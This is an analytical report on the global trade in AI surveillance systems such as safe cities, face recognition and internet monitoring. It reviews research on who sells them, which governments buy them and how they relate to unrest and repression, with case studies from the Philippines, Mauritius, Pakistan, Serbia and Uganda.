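# Exported AI surveillance systems and their effect on later AI models, norms and export controls

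## What is sold, who sells it, and how a sale could shape later AI

AI surveillance is the monitoring of people with software that automatically recognises faces, vehicles, behaviour or internet traffic. Many governments buy such software abroad, most often from Chinese companies but also from American, European, Israeli and Japanese ones. Researchers have spent years studying where the systems go and how police forces use them. They have given less attention to whether the sales also change AI itself, through the data developers train on, the research they pursue or the rules they follow, and there is less evidence on this question.

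The best-known product is the safe city, a package of cameras, recognition software and a police control room that a company (the vendor) sells to a government (the recipient government). Vendors also market it as a smart city. *Watching Huawei's “Safe Cities”*, a 2019 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports 73 such agreements in 52 countries for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei alone. The brief lists Huawei's safe city products, which include command centres, cameras, face and number-plate recognition, crowd monitoring, detection of abandoned objects and social media monitoring.

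A Philippine contract shows how large these sales can be. In November 2018 the interior department signed a $396.8 million deal with a Chinese state-owned builder, with Huawei supplying the equipment. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit*, an entry in a database of Chinese overseas lending, describes a plan for about 12,000 cameras, city control rooms, and a national centre linking the emergency line with the police, fire and prison services. China's state export bank agreed to lend $275.9 million of the price (the entry's title transposes two digits) over 20 years at 2% interest, with a seven-year grace period. In May 2022 an official announced that the project had halted indefinitely for lack of funds.

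Buyers also take on years of service and fees. Mauritius leased its 4,000 cameras and control centre through the national telephone company, which had a Chinese loan to help pay Huawei. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* lists the terms as $13 million in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next thirteen, or $410 million in all. Huawei had proposed the project in an unsolicited bid. Kasenally's *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* recounts that the government then used a national security exemption to skip competitive tender. Non-disclosure clauses kept the state's own auditors from reading the full contracts. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $12.54 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* describes 855 cameras in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan,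 financed by loans that the government expected to repay from traffic fines.

A camera network can identify people when it is linked to an identity register. The agency that keeps Pakistan's national identity database completed Islamabad's safe city system, which cost $125 million, according to Digital Rights Monitor. The Human Rights Research Center, an advocacy group, says face recognition in Pakistan links identity databases to real-time tracking. ProPakistani (2025) reported that 80% of the Islamabad system was near the end of its life by 2025, nine years after its launch. The replacement plan it described included better face recognition and about 3,187 new cameras, some of them at protest sites.

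### Three families of product

Face recognition software in public places finds a face in the video, converts it into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to others made from stored photographs. If the similarity passes a set threshold, the software alerts an operator. The procedure is the same for a watch list of two hundred suspects and for a national register, but with the register every adult is a possible match. Number-plate readers are simpler, and behaviour analysis, such as flagging a running crowd, doesn't require identifying anyone. Huawei's first trial in Serbia combined all three on nine cameras at five sites, according to the company's own account, as summarised by the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade.

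Internet monitoring equipment is installed in telecoms networks. Its main technique is deep packet inspection, which examines the content and pattern of internet traffic as it passes so that an operator can log, slow or block it. Encryption hides the content of most messages, but the addresses, sizes and timing of packets often still reveal which service a person is using. Pakistan paid the Canadian firm Sandvine $18.5 million for such a system, according to Feldstein in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*.

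Citizen databases combine records that separate agencies hold. Scoring systems also rate or sort people and tie benefits or penalties to the result. China's pandemic health code, for example, was an app that rated each user's likely exposure to the virus and so determined whether they could enter public places. Vendors often enter this business through contracts for government cloud storage and online services. CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* found that 77% of Huawei's such deals were in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "partly free" or "not free", much the same customer base as for its safe cities.

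The families overlap in practice, but they yield different data. Street footage can improve a face recogniser, and internet traffic logs can train software to spot a banned app. Neither is much use for the other purpose, so evidence about one family does not apply to another.

### The sellers

Chinese companies are the leading suppliers of AI surveillance technology. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found their technology in 63 countries, including Huawei's in at least 50. American firms, chiefly IBM, Palantir and Cisco, supplied 32 countries. Japan's NEC supplied 14, more than any other non-Chinese company, and firms from Germany, Israel and France also sold abroad. The Israeli company AnyVision was the largest face-recognition business outside China at that time, according to *Critiquing Carnegie's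 AI Surveillance Paper* by IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance.

Wealthy buyers use suppliers from several countries. Saudi Arabia contracted Huawei for safe cities, NEC for face-recognition cameras and the British arms maker BAE for mass surveillance systems that included internet interception, while Google and Microsoft ran cloud servers there. Rich democracies and China import surveillance equipment as well as selling it to poorer autocracies. The Israeli contractor Elbit built watchtowers on the Arizona border, and Marseille bought cameras from China's ZTE. European and American vendors sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these ended up with an entity in Xinjiang, the region where the authorities track the Uyghur minority.

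It is unclear how far Beijing directs its companies' sales. Cheap state loans suggest that the sales are state policy, but a Thai interior ministry official told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that Thais had to ask for it.

### The Carnegie index and the trouble with counting users

The 2019 paper came with the AI Global Surveillance Index, an early attempt to count the buyers. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They looked for signs that a government had safe-city platforms, face recognition or "smart policing" (software that analyses data to guide police work), and found at least one of the three in 75 of 176 countries.

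Each entry in the index records only whether AI surveillance is present. The index has no scale of intensity, so a single city's pilot counts the same as a national network. Feldstein did not try to separate lawful from unlawful surveillance because too much about actual use was hidden. Presence is therefore a poor measure of repression. The index lists 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, because democracies have more money for equipment and probably also because a method that relies on public documents finds more where governments publish their contracts. Military spending was a better predictor than regime type, and forty of the fifty biggest military spenders had AI surveillance.

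IPVM found errors in both directions. Some entries relied on evidence of ordinary cameras without AI, including two case studies from 2009, and one Canadian source concerned a private shopping mall. But Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, was already selling AI cameras in virtually every country, so the count of 75 countries looks low. Feldstein accepted several corrections and replied that the index was meant to capture government use at scale, such as a thousand face-recognition cameras wired to an operations centre, rather than a few bought by a police department. That is a fair reply about the index's aim, but a yes-or-no entry cannot show the scale of use.

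The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total from 75 countries to 97, out of 179. It also added social media surveillance as a category and left out automated border gates at airports, so the increase reflects changed rules and better searching as well as real spread. Greitens (2020) compared other counts of countries using Chinese surveillance technology, which were 18 in a Freedom House report and 43 in an Australian one, with Huawei's own claim of safe-city customers in more than 100. Huawei's figure deserves the least weight because the company has a product to sell.

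The evidence on how far these systems have spread is fairly good, at least as a minimum count, but it shows little about how they are used. Biometric Update's *Pakistan safe city project stalls* reports that about 2,500 of Lahore's 7,678 safe-city cameras did not work and that almost all of the 1,000 face-recognition cameras were out of order. Police in India, by contrast, routinely use face recognition in search operations that often target poor neighbourhoods with many Muslim residents. An index would record face recognition the same way in both cases. Vendors' figures are no better a guide. Huawei claimed that crime fell 46% in 2015 in the areas its Kenyan system covered. CSIS compared this with police statistics, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

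### Embedded values

Embedded values are choices that developers fix in a model, such as whom it detects or what it declines to say. Developers do this through the model's data, labels, error thresholds, training goals and defaults. The term does not imply that the system believes anything.

Huawei and Dahua, another Chinese camera maker, have worked with the Chinese government on pilots of camera software that sorts passers-by by ethnicity and is aimed at Uyghurs. Developers had to make "Uyghur" a category, collect and label faces, and train the model until it assigned the label reliably. A foreign buyer who switches off the ethnicity alert still owns a model that can assign the label.

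The default match threshold is a less obvious case. Whoever sets it decides how many innocent people the police may stop in order to miss fewer suspects. Suppose 50,000 people who are on no watch list pass a camera each day. With a false alarm rate (the share of searches on such people that wrongly return a match) of one in a thousand, the police get 50 false matches a day. At one in a hundred, they get 500.

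A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret text, and its developer's training choices affect its answers. A developer might remove accounts of the 1989 killings in Beijing from the training text, then reward the model for declining questions on the subject. The model would also refuse to answer a student abroad, even with no censor in her own country involved.

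Such choices also occur in democracies and in systems that are not exported. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in six countries, from American number-plate readers to a Chinese policing platform. They found features such as encoded group traits and weak human oversight under both democratic and autocratic governments, in varying combinations. Six hand-picked systems cannot show how common these features are. The study also looks at each system where a government deployed it, so it does not establish whether any of these features are passed on when a system is sold.

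### Three routes from a sale to a later model

The most direct possibility is data return, in which data flows from the recipient country back to the vendor or its research partners. Face recognisers tend to make more mistakes on groups that are scarce in the data they were trained on, so a company that has trained mostly on Chinese faces has reason to want footage from Manila or Lahore. It could get that footage through remote maintenance, cloud storage or a clause in the contract. CSIS suggested in 2019 that Huawei stood to gain foreign data to improve its technology, but gave no example. Biometric Update reported that a local partner in Lahore sued Huawei, alleging pressure to build backdoors to sensitive data. Even if a court upheld the allegation, that would show only that Huawei had access to the data, not that it trained models on it.

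Confirming this route requires a contract or server log showing that the data left the country, and a paper, patent or training record showing that developers used it. The case would be stronger if the vendor's errors on faces from that country fell more than those of competitors without the data, and weaker if the vendor could not access the stored data. Even establishing where the data is held can be difficult. In Mauritius, the government said the police held the footage, police officers testified that the telephone company did, and the company named a government data centre. A confirmed transfer might change a model's accuracy more than its values, although fewer errors on a population's faces also make the model better at tracking that population.

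Money and demand could steer research even if no data crosses a border. A police contract pays engineers to work on what police want, such as following one person across many cameras, and the code and skills then go into other products. A company whose research or software shifted towards those tasks after a contract, while similar companies without one did not shift, would be evidence of this effect. The evidence that exports steer research would be weaker if the work was under way before the contract, or if the company sold mostly at home, where domestic police contracts could have the same effect. Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, did 95% of its business in China when IPVM looked in 2019. For a firm like that, foreign orders may only add revenue from technology that domestic police had already shaped.

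The slowest way a sale could shape later AI is by changing what governments consider normal. Once a system is in place, officials may write laws to fit it, and neighbouring countries may copy the tender documents. Its functions may also enter a technical standard, a specification that companies build to and that buyers may write into contracts or law. Developers elsewhere who want the business then build the same functions. High replacement costs help keep the first design in place.

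Belgrade's case is still unresolved. Officials announced 1,000 face-recognition cameras in 2019, but Serbia had no rules for processing the biometric data, and Biometric Update's *Serbia lobbying Western support to carry on with smart city biometrics project* reported that the project had stalled for that reason. The authorities kept buying Huawei-based network equipment despite warnings from the European Union, according to documents described in *DW*, a report carried by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS. A Serbian law written around the functions already installed would be evidence that a sale can shape later rules, especially if drafts or minutes tied the wording to the system. A law that forbade those functions would count against this, as would the same rules appearing at the same time in countries that had bought nothing. British police run live face-recognition vans, for example,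 and a government could as easily copy the practice from them as from a vendor.

Resistance to a supplier is weaker counter-evidence than it seems, because the objection may not extend to the technology. The Philippine senator who tried to block money for the safe city project objected to Huawei as an espionage risk, and his budget clause would have allowed the same cameras from a supplier he trusted.

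## A record of 1,636 export deals and what it shows

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists individual export deals from 2008 to 2021. Counting deals rather than buyers can show when governments bought and how many sales each exporter made. The four economists, at MIT, Harvard and Oxford, wanted to know whether China has an unusual lead in this trade, whether its customers are less democratic than those of other exporters, and whether governments buy more in years of unrest. They circulated a first version in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Kao's website lists it as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit.

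The deal list records where the technology went and provides indirect evidence of why governments wanted it. It has no information on whether data returned to the vendors or how their later models changed.

### Finding and checking the deals

The search began with the 1,300 citations behind Feldstein's Carnegie index. A program downloaded the text of each source, and language-processing software picked out the exporting and importing countries, the company, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked whether each source described a real deal. Only 313 of the 1,300 did, but a bibliography also contains background reading, so the low share doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the index.

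The next search covered the website of every company in the Carnegie report, along with news about those companies. It added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. A manual check of all 206 Google sources that the software had rejected found two real deals. That is a low miss rate, but Google is one large American company, and the software may do worse with a small vendor whose announcements first have to be machine-translated.

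Because a report about surveillance states might have led the researchers mainly to notorious companies, they also ran the search on a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from Capital IQ, a commercial financial database. This added only 259 deals, bringing the total to 1,636, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China accounts for 250 of these deals and the United States for 215, so about 85% came from countries other than China. China has the most smart-city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124. Most of the analysis covers only the hundred largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals, including 238 from China to 83 countries and 211 from the United States to 57.

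The definition of a deal is broad. The list includes a Huawei safe city in Laos, a German company's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The stated subject is face recognition, but the titles of the last two deals don't mention it. The list also includes sales to private businesses, on the grounds that many are subcontracts for a government.

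The record includes the contract value for only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest, which suggests that the two groups are comparable in size per deal. The totals count every deal equally, although the Philippine safe city contract was worth nearly 18 times the median Chinese deal.

Much of the information comes from company press releases, and companies may prefer not to advertise sales to repressive governments. Beraja and colleagues reply that both American and Chinese companies have publicised such sales, to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia respectively. They also repeated several tests without any American exports and got very similar results. This addresses the concern that American secrecy distorts the comparison between China and all other exporters, but it could still distort a direct comparison between China and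 the United States. The record also omits sales that neither party announced, whatever the seller's country.

### China's lead over other exporters

Large economies export more of almost everything, so a raw count of deals doesn't show whether China is unusual in surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, which they took from United Nations trade statistics. They chose 16 product categories to represent "frontier" technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics. For each pair of countries and each product, they recorded whether any trade took place. They then estimated a regression, a statistical model of how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

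$$\text{trade}_{ijs} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{China}_i + \beta_2\,\text{AI}_s + \beta_3\,(\text{China}_i \times \text{AI}_s) + \text{controls}$$

Here $i$ is the exporter, $j$ the importer and $s$ the product, and the controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much more likely China is to have a trade link in surveillance AI than in other advanced products, relative to the same difference for other exporters. For other exporters, a link in surveillance AI is 35.6 percentage points less likely than a link in another advanced product. For China, the difference is 47.4 points higher, which makes a link in surveillance AI the more likely of the two.

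That number is large partly because the benchmark is weak. Only 33 of the hundred countries export any surveillance AI, so most of the "rest of the world" has none to sell. China's advantage over the United States alone was 17.2 points, which is still far more than chance would explain and probably a better guide to its lead over a serious competitor. The comparison products are also an odd choice to represent frontier technology, since one category covers steam turbines. The AI links come from announcements and news, while the other links come from trade statistics, which include small shipments that no one would announce.

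The paper suggests that China's lead comes partly from subsidies and other state support for AI, and partly from police contracts at home that gave companies both income and video for training their models.

### A tilt towards less democratic buyers

The study divides importers by their Polity score, a widely used rating of political regimes. It puts all countries scoring below 7 into one group, "autocracies and weak democracies", so this group includes both closed dictatorships and countries that hold real but flawed elections.

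Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals per country against 8.5 for the other group. They bought slightly less from China, averaging 1.6 deals against 2.2.

Autocracies and weak democracies buy surveillance AI about as readily as mature democracies do, but they buy less of other advanced technology. With controls for the size of the economies and distance, they are 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to import another advanced product from a given exporter. For surveillance AI the estimate is 3.3 points higher, so they are half a point less likely to import it. The abstract's claim that they are more likely to import the technology is therefore true only relative to their other imports.

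The tilt is much larger in China's exports of surveillance AI, where an autocracy or weak democracy is about 22 points more likely to be a customer than a mature democracy is. China's other advanced exports go to both groups at almost the same rate. The 22-point estimate has a standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, of about 10 points. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, so this one narrowly meets that threshold. For American surveillance AI exports, the corresponding figure is −1.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7, so there is no detectable tilt.

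Sales bans by American companies did not create the gap. IBM, Microsoft and Google, three of the 23 American companies in the data, have banned some sales of this kind, but the first ban dates from 2018, and in earlier deals American exports already leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points. Chinese exports leaned towards the other group by 16.6 points in those years, with a standard error of 9.9. The paper has identical figures for China, to the third decimal, in a separate check that uses only deals from the Carnegie bibliography. Perhaps both selections happen to produce the same list of buyers, or perhaps someone copied a column by mistake, but in either case the two checks are hardly independent confirmations.

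A bigger worry is that autocracies and weak democracies differ from mature democracies in more than politics. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that recipients of Chinese aid were more likely to buy. They also tested 167 other characteristics of importers, from book production to the number of riots. A large labour force (23.7 points) and a large population (21.5 points) each predicted purchases from China about as well as regime type did. High income per head predicted fewer purchases. Beraja and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so it is unclear how much of the link between regime type and purchases from China would remain after controlling for population and income per head.

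*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) did include all of these together, though for a different set of sales. It used AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects went mainly to populous and poorer countries and to those that already received Chinese aid. Regime type made no difference once the regression included these factors. About 90% of the money went on communications, so the contrast may be due to the type of product, and Carter and Carter treat face recognition as a separate case. Democracies received about 55% of the money, but without Indonesia nearly 70% went to autocracies.

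### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI for political control, they should buy more of it when that control is under threat. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted by software from news reports around the world. They checked whether each autocracy or weak democracy made a deal with a Chinese company in a given year. They compared each country with itself in other years, after removing changes common to all countries.

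A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, a typical-sized difference from the average, raised the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year by 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the controls. The standard errors run from 4.1 to 4.8 points, so the lowest estimate falls short of statistical significance at the customary 95% level and the others are almost exactly at the threshold. The paper's graphs show 90% confidence intervals, a more lenient standard.

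Several comparisons make the result more persuasive than those margins suggest. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. In years of unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI, and autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more of China's other advanced products. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern to surveillance AI sales, but Chinese investment and construction did not. This fits governments seeking tools of coercion better than it fits a general increase in business with China. Beraja and colleagues take the timing as a sign that unrest causes purchases.

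Part of the problem is that "unrest" is defined broadly. It covers 12 of the database's 20 broad types of event, more than 18 million events in all, including investigations, demands, expressions of disapproval and sanctions as well as protests and violence. Two of the paper's three sample headlines report arrests of activists or monks, so the measure includes some of the government's own repression. A government that had already decided on a crackdown could make arrests and order cameras in the same year, and the regression would treat the purchase as a response to unrest.

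Negotiating and financing a city-wide camera system can also take more than a year, so some of the same-year deals were probably under discussion before the unrest began. News coverage could be another problem, because a country that attracts more reporters in a given year may have more recorded unrest and more recorded deals. Mature democracies show no such pattern, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out for countries the foreign press usually ignores.

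It is also doubtful that the pattern is specific to China. The same test on American exports gave estimates between 0.110 and 0.236, all larger than the Chinese estimates of 0.073 to 0.097 if both tables measure deals in the same way. None of the American estimates is statistically significant, because their standard errors were about 0.14 to 0.15. Beraja and colleagues conclude that countries in unrest do not turn to American suppliers in particular, but with errors that large, the test could have missed an effect as big as China's.

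### Imports and the decline of elections

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw their elections get worse. The index of election quality draws on a database of elections that records details including whether opposition leaders could run, whether the media favoured the incumbent, whether people died in election violence and whether foreign monitors could attend. The comparison is between each country's average in 2005–2007 and its average around 2020. One standard deviation more Chinese deals in years of high unrest went with a fall of 0.556 on the index (standard error 0.209), which is large given that the index's standard deviation across all the countries is about 0.7. Mature democracies showed no consistent decline.

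Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control; they do not claim that the imports caused the decline. Their wording was bolder in the abstract of the 2023 version, where they wrote that China's exports "can enhance and beget more autocracies abroad". They left this out of the 2025 abstract, although they still say in the introduction that China's rise "may" have that effect.

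The paper's results for American exports support the more cautious view. Purchases from the United States in years of high unrest were associated with a fall of 0.671, slightly larger than the Chinese figure. The American estimate is noisier, with a standard error of 0.360, so it doesn't show that American technology is worse. But it is hard to argue from these results that the decline comes from something peculiar to Chinese products. As the paper points out, a government that wants more control can buy from either country.

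The smart-city deals should be the best test of state surveillance, because the government is the explicit buyer. For these deals alone, the fall was only 0.206, with a standard error of 0.240, which is indistinguishable from zero. Within the index, the fairness of elections, which covers bans on opposition candidates and harassment of opponents, showed no clear change. The peacefulness of elections fell most, by 0.774, but it covers riots, protests and deaths around elections, so it is partly another measure of unrest. Countries with turbulent years would tend to score badly on it whatever they bought. However, the fall shrinks only to 0.662 after controlling for total unrest.

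A version of the test that followed each country year by year gave firmer results. Election quality averaged lower over the three years after a year that combined high unrest with Chinese imports, and the same pattern held for fairness and for smart-city deals. The association therefore doesn't depend on a single method. But it still doesn't show whether buying cameras made governments more repressive or whether governments bought them because they already planned to be.

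Two conflicting definitions of "high unrest" add to the uncertainty. The text defines it as unrest above the median, which covers half of the observations. A table note defines it as unrest more than one standard deviation above the mean, which would cover only the most turbulent years. The two definitions could pick out quite different purchases.

The paper compares how many autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI in periods of high unrest, one did, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. The authors warn that the sample is small. If imports had no connection with democratisation, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test. Governments already moving towards democracy may also have been less interested in buying the technology.

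### Huawei equipment and control of the internet

Carter and Carter also tried to estimate how Huawei's projects affected online repression. They used a method called generalized synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without the project. First, they identified common patterns in how online repression rose and fell over time in countries that had received no Huawei project. They then used at least five years of data from before each recipient's project to estimate how closely that country followed each pattern, and projected its later level of repression from those patterns. They took the difference between the actual and projected levels as the project's effect.

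The outcomes were expert ratings of internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for political posts. All four rose in autocracies. Carter and Carter put the first three increases at 20 to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the rise in arrests at about 10%. These figures depend on which projects are counted. The gap for filtering is 2.22 points on the experts' scale. In autocracies with a project worth at least $10 million, filtering rose by 0.481 points, or 22% of the gap. With a threshold of $250,000, it rose by 0.279 points, or 13%. One would expect bigger projects to have a stronger effect if the equipment mattered, although the rise in arrests did not follow this pattern.

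Filtering rose slightly in democracies, although the paper's abstract reports no effect there. The increase was statistically significant at the 10% level or better in four of the five versions of the test. The other outcomes showed no consistent change. In a further analysis, democracies with active civil societies, working courts and free media were less likely to use Huawei equipment for online repression.

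Carter and Carter tested whether experts simply assume that repression has increased when they see a large Chinese presence in a country. They looked at Chinese aid, weapons and other official finance, and found no similar rise in the ratings. They also got much the same results with Freedom House's separate ratings. General growth in internet and telephone use had no such effect either, so having more people online doesn't by itself explain the result. Secret contracts probably make their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group will have received Chinese equipment that AidData didn't record.

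These checks make the study considerably stronger evidence of an effect than the decline in election quality. The method can't rule out that a leader decided to clamp down on the internet and ordered the equipment as part of the same plan. In that case, the equipment may have made the plan possible, or another supplier's might have worked just as well. Carter and Carter suggest that the effect is unique to Huawei, but they did not compare its projects with contracts won by Ericsson or Nokia. A cleaner test would compare governments that received their systems with governments whose deals collapsed for unrelated reasons, as the Philippine deal did. The results also concern control of the internet up to 2017, so they provide little evidence about face-recognition cameras, the subject of the trade data.

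SAIIA (2020), a South African foreign policy institute, is more sceptical. It concluded from funding trends and case studies that Chinese financing of communications in Africa had not made governments more authoritarian or spread a Chinese model of the internet, though it accepted that safe cities could expose people to intrusive surveillance where regulation was weak. Its findings conflict less with Carter and Carter's than they appear to, since an autocracy can filter more websites and arrest more critics without becoming a different kind of regime.

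*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, found only limited support for the idea that Chinese surveillance exports reduce unrest, and some sign that protest rises in the short term. A student thesis deserves less weight than the larger studies, and the timing of purchases could also explain its result. Beraja and colleagues found that governments buy surveillance systems when protest is already growing, so protest may be high just after a purchase even if the equipment helps police contain it.

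## Safe-city systems in eleven African countries

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, a study from March 2026, covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It adds detail missing from statistics on deals and repression, which can't show how police use a control room once it works. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, published it with the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries. Members of the network wrote the study, and Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it.

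The evidence on purchases is fairly good, but the evidence on use varies a lot by country. Purchases and use can affect later AI models only indirectly, through vendors' continued access to the systems they sold.

### What the eleven governments bought

The researchers studied systems that monitor public places by recognising faces or number plates, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. This excludes internet filters such as Ethiopia's. They found at least $2 billion in spending. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* explains why the true total is higher. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret. The researchers found no figures for two of the eleven countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine, and they did not cover the continent's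 other 44 countries.

Nigeria is the largest known buyer, at over $470 million, followed by Mauritius at $456 million and Kenya at $219 million. These three account for more than half of the total, but the ranking below Nigeria is uncertain. AidData lists lease payments of $410 million over twenty years for Mauritius, so if the study's figure is based on the same lease, much of it is money the government has promised but not yet spent. Drawing on an earlier study by the same network, Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, put Zambia's safe-city spending at over $250 million, which would place Zambia ahead of Kenya. The two studies may have counted different contracts, or Zambia may be one of the two countries for which the later study has no figures.

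Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay* reports that the countries had 35,542 smart cameras by 2025, about 10,000 of them in Nigeria. That count excludes Zimbabwe, for which the researchers had no figure. Buying has continued, and ADF Magazine, a US military publication, reports that Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement on 13 March 2026, the day after the study came out.

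Roberts has said that the market across Africa could reach $10 billion. Scaling up the $2 billion for eleven countries to all 55 gives exactly that figure. If he calculated it that way, his estimate is rough, because the eleven include Nigeria, Egypt, Algeria and Kenya, four of the continent's biggest economies.

Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries. The study's subtitle refers to "Chinese AI surveillance", so the researchers may have chosen countries partly because Chinese vendors were active there. Tech Digest also lists suppliers from nine other countries, including South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and France.

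### From a Chinese loan to a working control room

A tied loan is one that the borrower must spend with particular suppliers, usually companies from the lender's own country. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports a typical example from the researchers. China Eximbank, the state export bank, might lend $250 million on condition that the government buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE will build and service.

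The vendor may propose the project, as Huawei did in Mauritius, or a government may seek out a vendor. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) argues that research concentrates on what suppliers want and neglects this local demand. Once the government and vendor agree on the equipment and price, the government borrows most of the money from a Chinese bank. The choice of lender therefore largely determines the vendor, and a Korean or French competitor would have to offer cheap credit as well as good equipment.

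The loan pays the vendor, which installs the cameras, connects them to a data centre and a control room, and trains the police who will work there. The government must repay the bank, and it usually still needs the vendor for maintenance and upgrades.

Ghana, which is not among the eleven, bought its system in stages. Roberts describes a $176 million contract from 2012 with two Chinese companies, Huawei and Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology, for 800 cameras. A second contract, in 2018, was for 8,400 more. China Eximbank provided $200 million for the second phase and Barclays Bank of Ghana $35.5 million, so about 85% of the finance was Chinese. The wider project includes 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a larger data centre with a backup, and software to analyse the video.

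The first phase cost $220,000 per camera and the second about $28,000. Perhaps the first contract also paid for a control room and network that later cameras could share. If so, a government that changed vendors between phases would have to pay for some of that again, which is a strong reason to stay with the original vendor.

Wakabi said in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that parliaments and the public rarely learn how the systems work, where the data is stored or who can see it. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether a vendor copies footage for its own use, apart from a few known deals, such as Zimbabwe's agreement to share facial data with the Chinese company CloudWalk.

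### Uganda's cameras and number plates

In 2019 the Ugandan police spokesman, Fred Enanga, said that the force had a contract with Huawei for cameras across the country and already used face recognition. BusinessDay reported that installation in Kampala, the capital, was about 85% complete. The price was $126 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Kisakye, in Uganda's *Observer*, gives a total of 1,800 cameras, all connected to a national police command centre.

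The best-documented political use came in November 2020. Police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and opposition presidential candidate known as Bobi Wine, while he was campaigning. During two days of protests, 54 people died, according to *Uganda 2020*, a human rights report. Police then confirmed that they were using the Huawei cameras to find suspects.

Accounts differ on how many people Ugandan police found using camera images. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* reports that police used the images to track down more than 836 people. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the cameras helped trace "some of" the more than 836 people police had arrested. The second version is more plausible because police had other ways of finding people. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City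 Rioters* (2020) describes covert monitoring by the security agencies and says arrested protesters were identifying their companions.

It is also unclear whether software made the identifications. The *Kampala Post* reported that police made arrests after "scrutinizing the videos", which could mean that officers watched the recordings themselves. Roberts later wrote that Huawei's face recognition was used to target hundreds of Kyagulanyi's supporters for arrest, which is more than the police confirmed. The government said it was pursuing rioters, and some of the people on the recordings may have committed crimes. Case files could settle both points if they recorded how police first identified each suspect and what the suspect had allegedly done.

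Uganda has since added a vehicle-tracking system. In July 2021 the government announced an agreement with Joint Stock Company Global Security, which is registered in Russia. The two will run the system together for ten years before the company hands it over, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023). Motorists partly fund the system through registration fees of $13 to $190. A transport ministry spokesperson told Human Rights Watch that the new plate and face recognition cameras would "complement" the existing police network.

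Pulitzer Center's *How Uganda's Digital Number Plates Became Spy Tools* (2025), an investigation by the Ugandan magazine *The Independent*, found that by 2025 the plate system operated from the command centre where police watch the Huawei cameras. The plates contain radio chips, and roadside cameras also read the numbers and record the place and time. Enough of these records can show where a driver regularly goes and whom they meet. An anonymous police source told the magazine that the surveillance worked in demonstrations, but that the system was still largely in a trial phase and that the Russian company controlled key parts of it.

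Joel Ssenyonyi, the leader of the opposition in parliament, believes the cameras' real purpose is to follow President Museveni's opponents. He told the magazine that there were cameras at every corner around Kyagulanyi's home. Anyone could check that by counting the cameras there and on similar streets. Finding out how police use the recordings would require access logs or testimony from inside the control room.

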